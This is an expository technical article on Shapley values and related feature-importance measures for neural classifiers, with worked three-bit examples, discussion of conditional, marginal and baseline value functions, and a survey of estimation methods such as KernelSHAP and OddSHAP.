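# Shapley values, mutual information and precision as measures of feature importance in neural classifiers

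## What does it mean for a feature to be important to a classifier?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam". A neural classifier computes this function with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The network receives each input as a list of numbers, and each component of the list is a feature. In a table of loan applicants, a feature is a column such as age or income. In a photograph, it is a pixel or a patch of pixels treated as one unit. Measures of feature importance quantify how much each feature matters to the class the network outputs.

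A neural classifier learns its rule from data, and people can't simply read that rule off its millions of weights, so they ask which features a decision depends on. The answer sometimes exposes a fault. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) describes image classifiers that use water as evidence for the class "ship". Ships in the training photographs nearly always float on water, so this shortcut does well in testing, but it would presumably fail on a ship in dry dock. Sometimes the person affected by the decision wants to know the reasons for it. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer is entitled to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision.

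A list of feature scores could be part of such an explanation, but probably not all of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, distinguishes attribution from explanation. Attribution splits one prediction into a contribution from each feature, while explanation also covers rules, similar past cases and accounts of what would have changed the outcome.

Wäldchen names Shapley values, mutual information and precision as the most prominent ways to define a feature's importance. They come from game theory, information theory and rule-based explanation, but all three require a way to run a classifier on part of an input.

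### Running a classifier on part of an input

We number the features 1 to d and write x for an input, which the classifier f assigns to class 0 or class 1. A feature subset S is any set of features that we treat as known, and x_S is the values of x for the features in S. If x is a photograph and S is the set of pixels in its lower half, x_S is the lower half of the photograph.

We can't directly compute what the classifier would output if only x_S were known, because the function f takes d numbers and can't process a partial input such as half a photograph. Anyone who wants to "remove" features therefore has to choose a convention for handling the missing ones. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that rest on removal. Some set the missing features to zero or to grey, some blur them, some fill them in from other inputs, and some train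 new models that can handle missing features.

The convention that all three measures share, at least in principle, is to average. Let D be the data distribution, the probability distribution from which inputs come. Keep x_S fixed and let everything else vary the way it varies in D among inputs that agree with x on S. This is the conditional distribution, written D given x_S. For the photograph, it is the distribution of all the pictures that could plausibly sit above that lower half. Now run the classifier on inputs from this distribution and note how often it outputs class 1. That frequency is the conditional class probability:

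p_S(x) = P[ f(y) = 1, given that y_S = x_S ], with y drawn from D.

When S is empty, p_S(x) is the share of all inputs that the classifier puts in class 1. When S contains every feature, no feature can vary, so p_S(x) equals f(x), which is 0 or 1. Some papers, such as *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), label the classes −1 and 1 and use the average output instead. That average is 2p_S(x) − 1, so it carries the same information.

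Covert and colleagues use the laws of probability to argue for averaging over D given x_S, even though filling the gap with grey is much easier. Suppose we treat the classifier's output as the probability of class 1 given the whole input, and want a matching probability given x_S alone. By the law of total probability, we must take the classifier's output on each possible completion of x_S, multiply it by the probability of that completion given x_S, and sum the results. The classifier determines the outputs and the distribution of inputs determines the probabilities, so no other choice is possible.

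The argument is sound, but it holds for any distribution of inputs, so it doesn't by itself favour D. As Covert and colleagues point out, grey filling also passes the test if we assume a distribution that puts all its weight on the grey values. The reason to prefer D is that the inputs actually come from it. However, D given x_S is generally unknown for data as complicated as images.

A feature's Shapley value is the change in p_S(x) from adding that feature to the known features S, averaged over the different subsets S could be. Mutual information measures how much learning the features in S reduces uncertainty about the class, on average. Precision measures how often the class stays the same as at x when the features outside S vary.

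### A classifier with three bits

A small example with three features, each 0 or 1, illustrates p_S. X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips. X3 is a noisy copy of X1 that equals X1 with probability 0.9. The classifier outputs 1 only if X1 = X2 = 1, and it does not use X3.

There are eight possible inputs. The four in which X3 matches X1 each have probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the other four each have probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. Our example is the input x = (1,1,1), for which the classifier outputs 1. p_S(x) is the total probability of the inputs that agree with x on S and have output 1, divided by the total probability of all inputs that agree with x on S.

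| Known features S | Probability of agreeing with x on S | Probability of agreeing and having output 1 | p_S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| {1} | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| {2} | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| {3} | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| {1,2} | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| {2,3} | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.225 | 0.225 | 1 |

The table needs a row for every subset because considering features one at a time can be misleading. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses the standard example, in which the features are two independent fair bits and the output is 1 exactly when they differ. Knowing either bit alone leaves the probability of class 1 at 0.5, but knowing both determines the output. Anyone who looked at the features one at a time would conclude that neither was relevant to the output.

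The rows with feature 3 are unusual. Changing X3 never changes the output, but learning that X3 = 1 raises the probability of class 1 from 0.25 to 0.45, because X3 = 1 is good evidence that X1 = 1. Once X1 is known, X3 adds no information about the class, so the rows for {1} and {1,3} are the same.

Raskutti and colleagues classify definitions of importance by what makes a feature irrelevant. X3 is irrelevant if the test is whether the function ever depends on it, or whether it adds information once all the other features are known. It is relevant if the test is whether it carries any information about the output on its own. The first two tests can also give different results. If two features are always equal and a model outputs their average, the function depends on both, but neither adds information once the other is known. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as different questions and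 don't look for a single correct one, which seems right. A statement like "feature 3 is important" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test.

The same puzzle occurs in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but deliberately excluded body mass index. They then computed importance in two ways. The first conditions on a feature's value, as p_S does, which also updates the distribution of the other features. The second sets the feature to its value and draws the others as if they were independent of it. Body mass index received some importance under the first method but none under the second. Likewise, in the three-bit example, setting X3 to 1 by the second method would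 leave the probability of class 1 at 0.25.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested this on two cases. In the first, a refused loan applicant wants to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's features both ways, moved up to ten of them to the average value, and found that following the ranking from setting features cut the predicted risk of default much faster. The design of the test nearly guarantees this result, because for a linear model the score from setting a feature equals, apart from its sign, the change in output from moving that feature to its average. The argument about purpose doesn't need the experiment, since changing a feature that the bank's model ignores cannot help the applicant.

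In their other case, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditioning recovered more of the 40 than ranking by setting, because conditioning also gives credit to correlated genes that the model skipped. A biologist looking for the genes that affect drug response would want this, though an engineer debugging the model might not.

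Neither procedure shows what would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most attribution scores describe associations relative to some reference distribution, and are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state. For example, an applicant who raises their income may also change their savings and debts, but a score computed by changing one input at a time does not account for those changes.

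### One prediction or many, output or label

The table covers only one input, (1,1,1). Importance for a single prediction, such as the phone customer's refusal, is called local importance, and it can differ a great deal from input to input. No single feature determines the output at (1,1,1), but at (0,1,0), X1 = 0 makes the probability of class 1 zero whatever the other two features are.

A regulator or a hospital choosing a model is more likely to ask the global question of how much a feature matters on average over D. Local and global importance are often linked by averaging. Covert and colleagues show, for example, that the accuracy a model loses over a whole dataset when features are missing is the average of the losses on individual inputs. But a feature that decides the outcome for only one applicant in a thousand will have a small global score, because the average hides how much it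 matters in that one case.

The other distinction is between features that matter for the classifier's output f(x) and features that matter for the true label c(x), which the classifier is meant to predict. Suppose that in the three-bit example the true label is 1 exactly when X2 = X3 = 1. The classifier, which uses only X1 and X2, is then wrong only when X2 = 1 and X3 differs from X1. This happens 5% of the time, so the classifier is good by most standards. Yet it uses X1, which does not help determine the label, instead of X3, which does.

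Confusing the two questions leads to disputes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects that many popular methods give importance to suppressor variables, features that have no statistical link to the true label but help a model cancel out noise. For example, two sensor readings might share the same background noise, with only the first also containing a signal of disease. A sensible classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so its output depends on the second reading even though that reading alone carries no information about the disease.

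Whether that reading should be called important depends on what the score is for. A high score would mislead a doctor who wants to check the model against medical knowledge, which is the concern in the paper, but a score of zero would mislead someone who wants to know what the classifier computes.

The formulas work with either f or c. Wäldchen and colleagues define mutual information and precision for the true class c(x), whereas Wäldchen's earlier paper defines precision for the output f(x). For an accurate classifier, the two versions will usually be close on average but can differ greatly at particular inputs. In the example with 5% error, the input (1,1,0) gets output 1 but has true label 0, so when all three features are known, the probability of class 1 is 1 for the output and 0 for the label.

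## How do Shapley values define importance?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how people who earn something together should divide it. This is difficult because the amount each person adds depends on who else is there. For example, a second driver is worth a lot to a removals firm with two vans but nothing to a firm with one. Shapley assumed that we know what every possible subgroup would earn by itself, and wrote v(S) for the earnings of subgroup S. He imagined the members joining one at a time, in random order, each receiving the amount by which earnings rise when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders.

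To apply this to a classifier, we treat the features as the members, and a feature joins when we reveal its value. The value function v(S) is now a number that describes the classifier's output when we know only the features in S. With d features there are d! orders, and the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = average over all d! orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], where S is the set of features revealed before i.

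Many orders put the same set S before feature i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, so we can also write

φ_i = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others.

Averaging over orders gives credit to both fair bits in the example where the output is 1 exactly when they differ. At an input with output 1, revealing one bit leaves the probability of class 1 at 0.5, and then revealing the other raises it to 1. Each bit is revealed second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 0.5 increase, or 0.25.

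### The axioms and what they apply to

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features). If v(S) is the conditional class probability p_S(x), this total is f(x) minus the fraction of all inputs that are in class 1, so the values add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one. Symmetry means two features get equal values if adding either one to any set of the other features has the same effect on v.

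Under the null player axiom, a feature gets a Shapley value of zero if adding it never changes v, whichever other features we already know. Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. For a model that averages the outputs of ten networks, we can therefore compute Shapley values for each network separately and average them.

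All four axioms concern v, not the classifier f. If adding feature i never changes v, it doesn't follow that f ignores feature i, nor does the reverse follow. Much of the dispute below comes from this difference.

Several groups had already used Shapley values to explain models before Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the approach its usual name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered explanations that write a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature, and showed that six existing methods have this form. They then argued that only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the base value and the features' numbers add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before when added to any set of the other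 features.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) identifies a mistake in this proof, which treats symmetry as redundant. If we add features in one fixed order and credit each with the resulting change in the model's output, the attributions also have the three properties, but they favour features that come late in the order when the model multiplies its inputs. Restoring symmetry as a requirement corrects the theorem.

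Even after the repair, a more serious gap remains because the theorem identifies the right way to divide v but doesn't determine v itself. Lundberg and Lee chose the average output given the known features. Because this is hard to compute, they suggested approximating it by treating the features as independent. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, note that two of the most popular SHAP algorithms typically compute the approximation. So a paper can define SHAP values using the average given the known features but report values that assume the features are independent.

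### Three value functions

Let y be an input drawn from D, and write (x_S, y_rest) for the input that takes its values from x on S and from y everywhere else. The three main choices are:

- Conditional: v(S) = P[ f(y) = 1, given that y_S = x_S ]. This is p_S(x).
- Marginal: v(S) = P[ f(x_S, y_rest) = 1 ]. We draw the unknown features from D without regard to the known ones.
- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), where b is a fixed reference input, such as an all-black image or a table row of averages.

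Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" because the known features are set rather than observed. For models with numerical outputs, average outputs replace the probabilities.

If the features are independent, the conditional and marginal Shapley values are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that averaging baseline Shapley values over baselines drawn at random from D gives the marginal values.

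We now work through the three-bit classifier at (1,1,1). It outputs 1 only if X1 = X2 = 1. X3 copies X1 correctly 90% of the time. Using p_S(x) from the earlier table, we get the following increases in the probability of class 1 for each of the six orders.

| Order of revealing | Rise from X1 | Rise from X2 | Rise from X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
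| X2, X1, X3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average (conditional Shapley value) | 0.208 | 0.408 | 0.133 |

X3 gets credit in the three orders that reveal it before X1, because it is then good evidence about X1. Most of this credit would otherwise go to X1, which ends up with about half the value of X2 even though the classifier treats X1 and X2 identically.

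In the marginal version, revealing X3 has no effect on how we draw X1, so v depends only on how many of features 1 and 2 are in S. v is 0.25 with neither, 0.5 with one and 1 with both. X1 and X2 each get 0.375 and X3 gets 0. Both sets of values sum to 0.75, the gap between the output of 1 and the average of 0.25.

Baseline values depend heavily on the baseline. With (0,0,0), X1 and X2 get 0.5 each. With (0,1,0), X1 gets all the credit, since X2 already has the right value. With (1,1,0), every feature gets zero, because the output at the baseline is already 1. Sundararajan and Najmi see some of this dependence as useful. For a refused loan applicant, we could choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. But often there is no obvious baseline.

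### Should an unused feature get credit?

Critics of conditional values object to the 0.133 for X3. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the simplest case, in which two bits are always equal and the model outputs the first. At (1,1), each bit has a conditional Shapley value of 0.25, although the model doesn't use the second bit.

Their argument is causal. They distinguish a feature of the real world, such as a person's income, from the number typed into the program. In the world, income and savings may affect each other. Inside the program, the typed numbers are the causes and the output is the effect, and changing one number does not change the others. To find out what an input does, we should therefore set its value and draw the other inputs from their usual joint distribution, which is the marginal version. On this view, Lundberg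 and Lee's approximation was already the right quantity, and researchers who try to improve it by estimating the conditional distribution make it worse.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, in which marginal Shapley values came out closer to the true contributions. These tests add little because the researchers defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

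Sundararajan and Najmi raise the same objection with a fairness example. Suppose a company obeys a rule to keep some attribute out of its model. That attribute may still get a large conditional value, which would make it look as if the company broke the rule. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available measurements, but the other seven still got nonzero conditional values.

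They found a further problem when they estimated the conditional average directly from the data, by averaging over patients who share the known values. If no other patient has exactly the same value for blood pressure, blood sugar or any other feature, revealing one feature leaves only the original patient in the average. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same Shapley value, whatever the model does. The defect is in the estimate rather than the definition, but anyone who wants conditional values has to estimate them somehow.

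They prefer baseline values, which they proved are the only values that satisfy a longer list of axioms. These axioms are stated for f instead of v, and they require that a feature f doesn't use get zero. The proof improves on applying Shapley's theorem to an arbitrary v, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a good proxy deserves credit, because the axioms rule that out.

### Should we run the classifier on impossible inputs?

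Marginal and baseline values have the opposite problem, because computing them combines part of one input with part of another, and the result may be something that never occurs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show this with a handwritten digit in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. When they keep some of its pixels and fill in the rest from other digits, the images are a jumble of strokes. The network wasn't trained on such images, so its outputs on them may be arbitrary, yet they count toward the average like any others.

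They tested whether this leads to wrong answers on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Marginal values failed to do so about a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two thirds of the time at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values fail because their calculation mixes cases, and mixing two normal cases with different hidden bits creates the same outlier pattern the values are supposed to explain. This test is stronger evidence than the tests on linear models, since the right answer comes from how the data were made and not from either formula.

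Frye and colleagues also showed that marginal Shapley values can hide a model's dependence on a feature. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values of the two networks stayed similar. The new network could match most of the original's predictions while relying less on the sex column because other columns, such as relationship status, largely reveal a person's sex.

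The effect is extreme when X3 is a perfect copy of X1. A classifier that uses X1 and X2 then gives the same output on every possible input as one that uses X3 and X2. For both classifiers, the conditional values at (1,1,1) are 0.167 for X1, 0.417 for X2 and 0.167 for X3. The marginal value is 0.375 for whichever copy appears in the formula and zero for the other. A company whose classifier uses a proxy for sex, but not sex itself, can therefore truthfully report a marginal value of zero for sex and still treat men and women differently. This property of marginal values is a strength if someone wants to know which column the program uses, but a weakness if they want to know which information its decisions follow.

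If the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the v(S) used for conditional Shapley values is the true probability of the label given x_S. A feature's value then depends only on how well it predicts the label, and no longer on the model itself. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of these models. The results agreed closely with the averaged conditional values of a single model trained on all ten features.

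### The model or the data

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the difficulties are a reason to avoid Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues disagree, and hold that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and they expect most explanations to be about the model, which favours marginal values.

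Chen and colleagues found that conditional values did better in their gene-expression example, but they got a similar benefit from marginal values after training a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation for 1,000 genes took six hours. So even a biologist who cares only about the data may not need conditional values.

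The distinction between "true to the model" and "true to the data" deals well with credit for unused features, but less well with impossible inputs. People who ask about a model usually want to know how it behaves on cases that occur. Marginal Shapley values mix that with its behaviour on cases that don't occur, so calling them "true to the model" is generous.

### Attempts to have both

One proposal weights each output by how likely the input is. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, define

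v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest),

where b is a baseline and p is the probability or density of the combined input under D. An impossible input then contributes nothing. They call the result Joint Baseline Shapley, and prove that this v is the only one satisfying a set of axioms that includes robustness: a change to the model on very unlikely inputs must have only a small effect on v.

Conditional values fail this test too, even though they only use realistic completions. The problem arises when x_S is itself a rare combination. All of its completions are then rare inputs, and ordinary testing can miss changes to the model's behavior on them. Yeh and colleagues took a network for census data with a built-in bias on sex and retrained it to reverse the bias on unrealistic inputs only, keeping more than 99% of its test predictions. The marginal and baseline values of sex turned negative,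 and a similar attack on the conditional values cut them by more than half. The Joint Baseline value barely changed.

However, the scores now explain f × p instead of f. In the three-bit example with baseline (0,0,0), X1 and X2 get 0.079 each and X3 gets 0.067. X3 scores nearly as high as the other two, even though the model doesn't use it, because (1,1,1) is nine times as likely as (1,1,0). Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe a worse case in which the model depends only on the first of two features and the density exactly cancels this dependence. The first feature gets a score of zero when they average over baselines.

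Taufiq and colleagues keep the marginal version but discard unrealistic inputs. They choose a region Z of sufficiently likely inputs, set the known features to their values in x, draw the rest independently of them, and average the output over only the draws that land in Z. On two crime datasets, they built classifiers that used only race for realistic inputs and only irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. Marginal, conditional and Joint Baseline values all ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. The restricted values ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

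This is a compromise, as they acknowledge, and it depends on the size of Z. If Z contains every input, we get the marginal values again. If Z contains only the four likely inputs in the three-bit example, where X3 equals X1, then setting X3 to 1 forces X1 to be 1 as well. The values become 0.167, 0.417 and 0.167, so X3 gets as much credit as X1. Excluding unrealistic inputs therefore gives credit to unused features again, at least when the correlation is this strong, and it's hard to see how any choice of Z could avoid that.

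Another option is to keep the conditional value function and change the orders. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders that reveal known causes before their effects. X3 is a copy of X1, so only the three orders with X1 before X3 count, and the values are 0.333 for X1, 0.417 for X2 and 0 for X3. If X1 were the copy and X3 the original, the probabilities would be the same, but the values would be 0.083 for X1, 0.4 for X2 and 0.267 for X3. The unused X3 would get over three times as much as X1, which the classifier does use, because X3 would be the root cause. Someone investigating discrimination may want to credit root causes in this way. In a census model, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts later features such as marital status and occupation.

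### Does the choice matter to the people who use the scores?

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the differences between Shapley variants matter in practice. They had 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, judge whether cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health were risky. Participants saw a model's risk score for each case. Most cases also included a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short written reasons generated from them, while the rest had no explanation, for comparison. The researchers randomly varied which of eight Shapley variants the chart used, without telling the participants. They collected 3,735 reviews.

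The variants included conditional and marginal values, and baselines of zero and the average. Another variant, "joint-marginal", draws each missing feature separately, so it ignores even the correlations among the missing features.

No variant produced a statistically significant change in accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those with no explanation. But the estimates are imprecise. For conditional values, the ratio was 0.99 with a standard error of 0.19, which is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

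Conditional values did raise confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by 1.58. Values built from counterfactuals (altered cases that would get a different prediction) multiplied them by 1.55, and the average baseline by 1.49. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without deciding any better. The joint-marginal version was rated clearest, with 1.52 times the average explanation's odds of a "clear" rating, and the zero baseline was rated least clear, with 0.57 times. Ignoring correlations isn't enough to make an explanation clear, because the zero baseline also ignores them, as does a version that draws missing features uniformly from a fixed range, which scored below average too, at 0.79 times.

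The conditional result is less certain because the researchers trained networks to predict the Shapley values quickly, and these predictions were not always accurate. For conditional values, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63% of the time, and for counterfactual values 53%, compared with at least 80% for the other six variants. Participants therefore saw the least accurate estimates for two of the three variants that raised confidence most. The models being explained were also logistic regressions and decision-tree ensembles on tabular data, so the findings may not carry over to neural networks or images.

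The researchers also checked whether standard automatic tests of explanations predicted the participants' ratings. One test removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. None of the test scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Participants reported lower confidence when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to understand.

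## How are Shapley values computed for a neural network?

Computing Shapley values involves two problems. The first is to evaluate v(S), the network's output when we know only the features in S, for a single subset S. This takes one run of the network with a baseline, but marginal values require an average over many runs, often 50 or 100. Conditional values also require an estimate of the conditional distribution, which is itself hard to obtain.

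The second problem is that the Shapley formula uses v(S) for all 2^d subsets. Three features need eight evaluations and 20 features need about a million, but an image cut into 196 patches needs about 10^59. Practical methods therefore evaluate v on a small sample of subsets and estimate the rest of the sum.

### Sampling random orders

The Shapley value of a feature is the average rise in v when we reveal it, over all orders. Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of orders instead. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, credit the method to a 2009 paper by Castro, Gómez and Tejada. It works as follows:

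1. Shuffle the features into a random order.
2. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and evaluate v after each.
3. Credit each feature with the rise in v at the moment we revealed it.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each feature's rises.

One order takes about d evaluations and gives one rise for every feature. The rises in an order always add up to v(all features) − v(no features), so the estimates have the right total even after a single order.

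For marginal values, we can save work by drawing one random input per order and filling in all the unknown features from it. Each rise is then noisier than if we had averaged over 100 inputs, but its expected value is still the marginal Shapley value. The averaging in step 4 reduces the noise from both the random orders and the random inputs.

Hoeffding's inequality tells us how many orders are enough. It limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. If v lies between 0 and 1, each rise lies between −1 and 1, and the average of m rises misses the true value by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). To get one feature within 0.05 at 95% confidence, we need

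m = 2 ln(40) / 0.05² ≈ 2,950 orders.

For 196 patches, this takes about 580,000 evaluations of v. To have 95% confidence that the estimates for all 196 patches are within 0.05 of their true values at once takes about 7,200 orders and 1.4 million evaluations.

The number of orders needed for one feature doesn't depend on the number of features or on the network, which is a strength of the method. But an error of 0.05 is large here, because the 196 values add up to at most 1 and so average at most about 0.005. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take a hundred times as many orders. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) raises the same concern about guarantees of this type when the values are very small.

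Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst possible variation, but the rises usually vary much less in practice. In the three-bit example, the rises for X1 range from 0.05 to 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so about 35 random orders would give an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) tested permutation sampling on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With 16 patches and 1,705 evaluations, or about 107 orders, the typical error was 0.011, while Hoeffding's inequality would have guaranteed only 0.26.

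### Patches and segments

A standard photograph for an image classifier has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. If each pixel were a feature, 2,950 orders would require 148 million evaluations, and most pixels would have Shapley values far too small to distinguish from sampling error. Researchers therefore usually group pixels. Squares of 16 × 16 pixels give the 196 patches above, and many vision transformers divide their input in the same way. Researchers can also use segments, which are regions of similar colour that follow the edges in the image.

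Scoring patches instead of pixels loses resolution. If a patch contains a bird's beak and some sky, both get the same score, and we can't tell which of them mattered. Segments separate objects from their background better, but they differ from image to image, and the scores also depend on the segmentation algorithm.

Grouping also changes the values of features outside the group. Suppose we merge X1 and X3 in the three-bit example by always revealing them together. The merged feature has a conditional Shapley value of 0.375, whereas the separate values of X1 and X3 sum to 0.342. X2's value falls from 0.408 to 0.375. A patch's score is therefore not the sum of its pixels' scores, and two studies that divide the same image into different patches can report different scores even if both compute them correctly.

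Most tests of accuracy use very coarse groups. Fumagalli and colleagues chose a 4 × 4 grid because 16 patches have only 2^16 = 65,536 subsets, few enough to compute exact values and compare the estimates with them. The errors may be different with 196 patches.

### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each evaluation of v for only two features, the one we have just revealed and the next one. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their SHAP paper, uses every evaluation for all the features at once. It approximates v by a sum with one number per feature:

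g(S) = v(no features) + sum of φ_i over the features i in S.

It then chooses the numbers φ_i that minimise the weighted squared error

sum over S of w(|S|) × [ v(S) − g(S) ]², with w(s) = 1 / [ s (d − s) × (number of subsets of size s) ].

The sum leaves out the empty set and the full set, for which g must equal v exactly. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the φ_i that minimize the error are the Shapley values, even if the best g fits v poorly.

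We can check this at (1,1,1) in the three-bit example. All six subsets have the same weight, 1/6, so the weights don't affect the result. The three values must add up to 0.75. The subset {1} would fit exactly if φ_1 were 0.25, and {2,3} would fit exactly if φ_2 + φ_3 were 0.65, which would make φ_1 equal to 0.10. The best compromise for φ_1 is the average, 0.175, and the same calculation gives 0.375 for X2 and 0.1 for X3. These add up to 0.65, which is 0.1 too low, so least squares adds a third of the difference to each. The result is 0.208, 0.408 and 0.133, the same as we found by averaging over the six orders.

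With many features, KernelSHAP samples subsets with probability proportional to w, evaluates v on them, and solves the regression using only those subsets. It draws very small and very large subsets most often. With 196 patches, it draws subsets of size 1 about 49 times as often as subsets of size 98.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) proposes a different sampling rule, LeverageSHAP, based on how strongly each subset can influence the regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that this amounts to drawing every subset size equally often. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), a number of evaluations proportional to d (log d)² is sufficient for LeverageSHAP, compared with d (log d)⁴ for KernelSHAP. These results describe how the number of evaluations grows with d, but the constants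 of proportionality are unspecified, so they can't be used to calculate how many evaluations to run.

### More accuracy from the same evaluations

In paired sampling, a popular trick, we evaluate v on each sampled subset S and also on its complement, the set of all the other features. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this benefits KernelSHAP, and Fumagalli and colleagues found a general reason. We can split v into an even part, the average of v(S) and v(complement of S), and an odd part, half their difference. Adding feature i to S changes the even part by some amount, and adding i to the set of all features outside S other than i changes it by the opposite amount. The Shapley formula gives these two changes equal weight, so they cancel. The Shapley values therefore depend only on the odd part, which each pair of evaluations gives directly.

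Pairing can still do worse than unpaired sampling because it halves the number of independent draws. *Adalina* (2026) derives the exact condition under which pairing lowers the error of a related estimator. Fumagalli and colleagues found that pairing helped on every dataset they tested.

The other way to improve KernelSHAP is to let g include interactions, which are extra terms for groups of features that have a joint effect. Pelegrina and colleagues fit all interactions up to a chosen size and take the Shapley values of the fitted function. With 196 patches, there are 19,110 pairs and over 1.2 million triples. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps the number manageable by using a quick tree-based model to find the few interactions that matter most. It considers only groups with an odd number of features, since the others belong to the even part.

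The table shows each method's root mean squared error on three of the eight tasks tested, at roughly 100 evaluations per feature. RegressionMSR, the strongest earlier method, fits an ensemble of decision trees to v and then corrects for the misfit.

| Model and features | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language network, 14 words or word pieces | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
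| Vision transformer, 16 patches | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Tree ensemble, 79 health-survey columns | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

OddSHAP ranked first on average over the eight tasks, but its advantage over RegressionMSR comes mostly from tree ensembles, and it did slightly worse on the two neural networks. Another method assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It did very well on several tree ensembles but worse than plain permutation sampling on both networks, which suggests that networks rely on these larger interactions. A method's accuracy on tree ensembles is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on networks.

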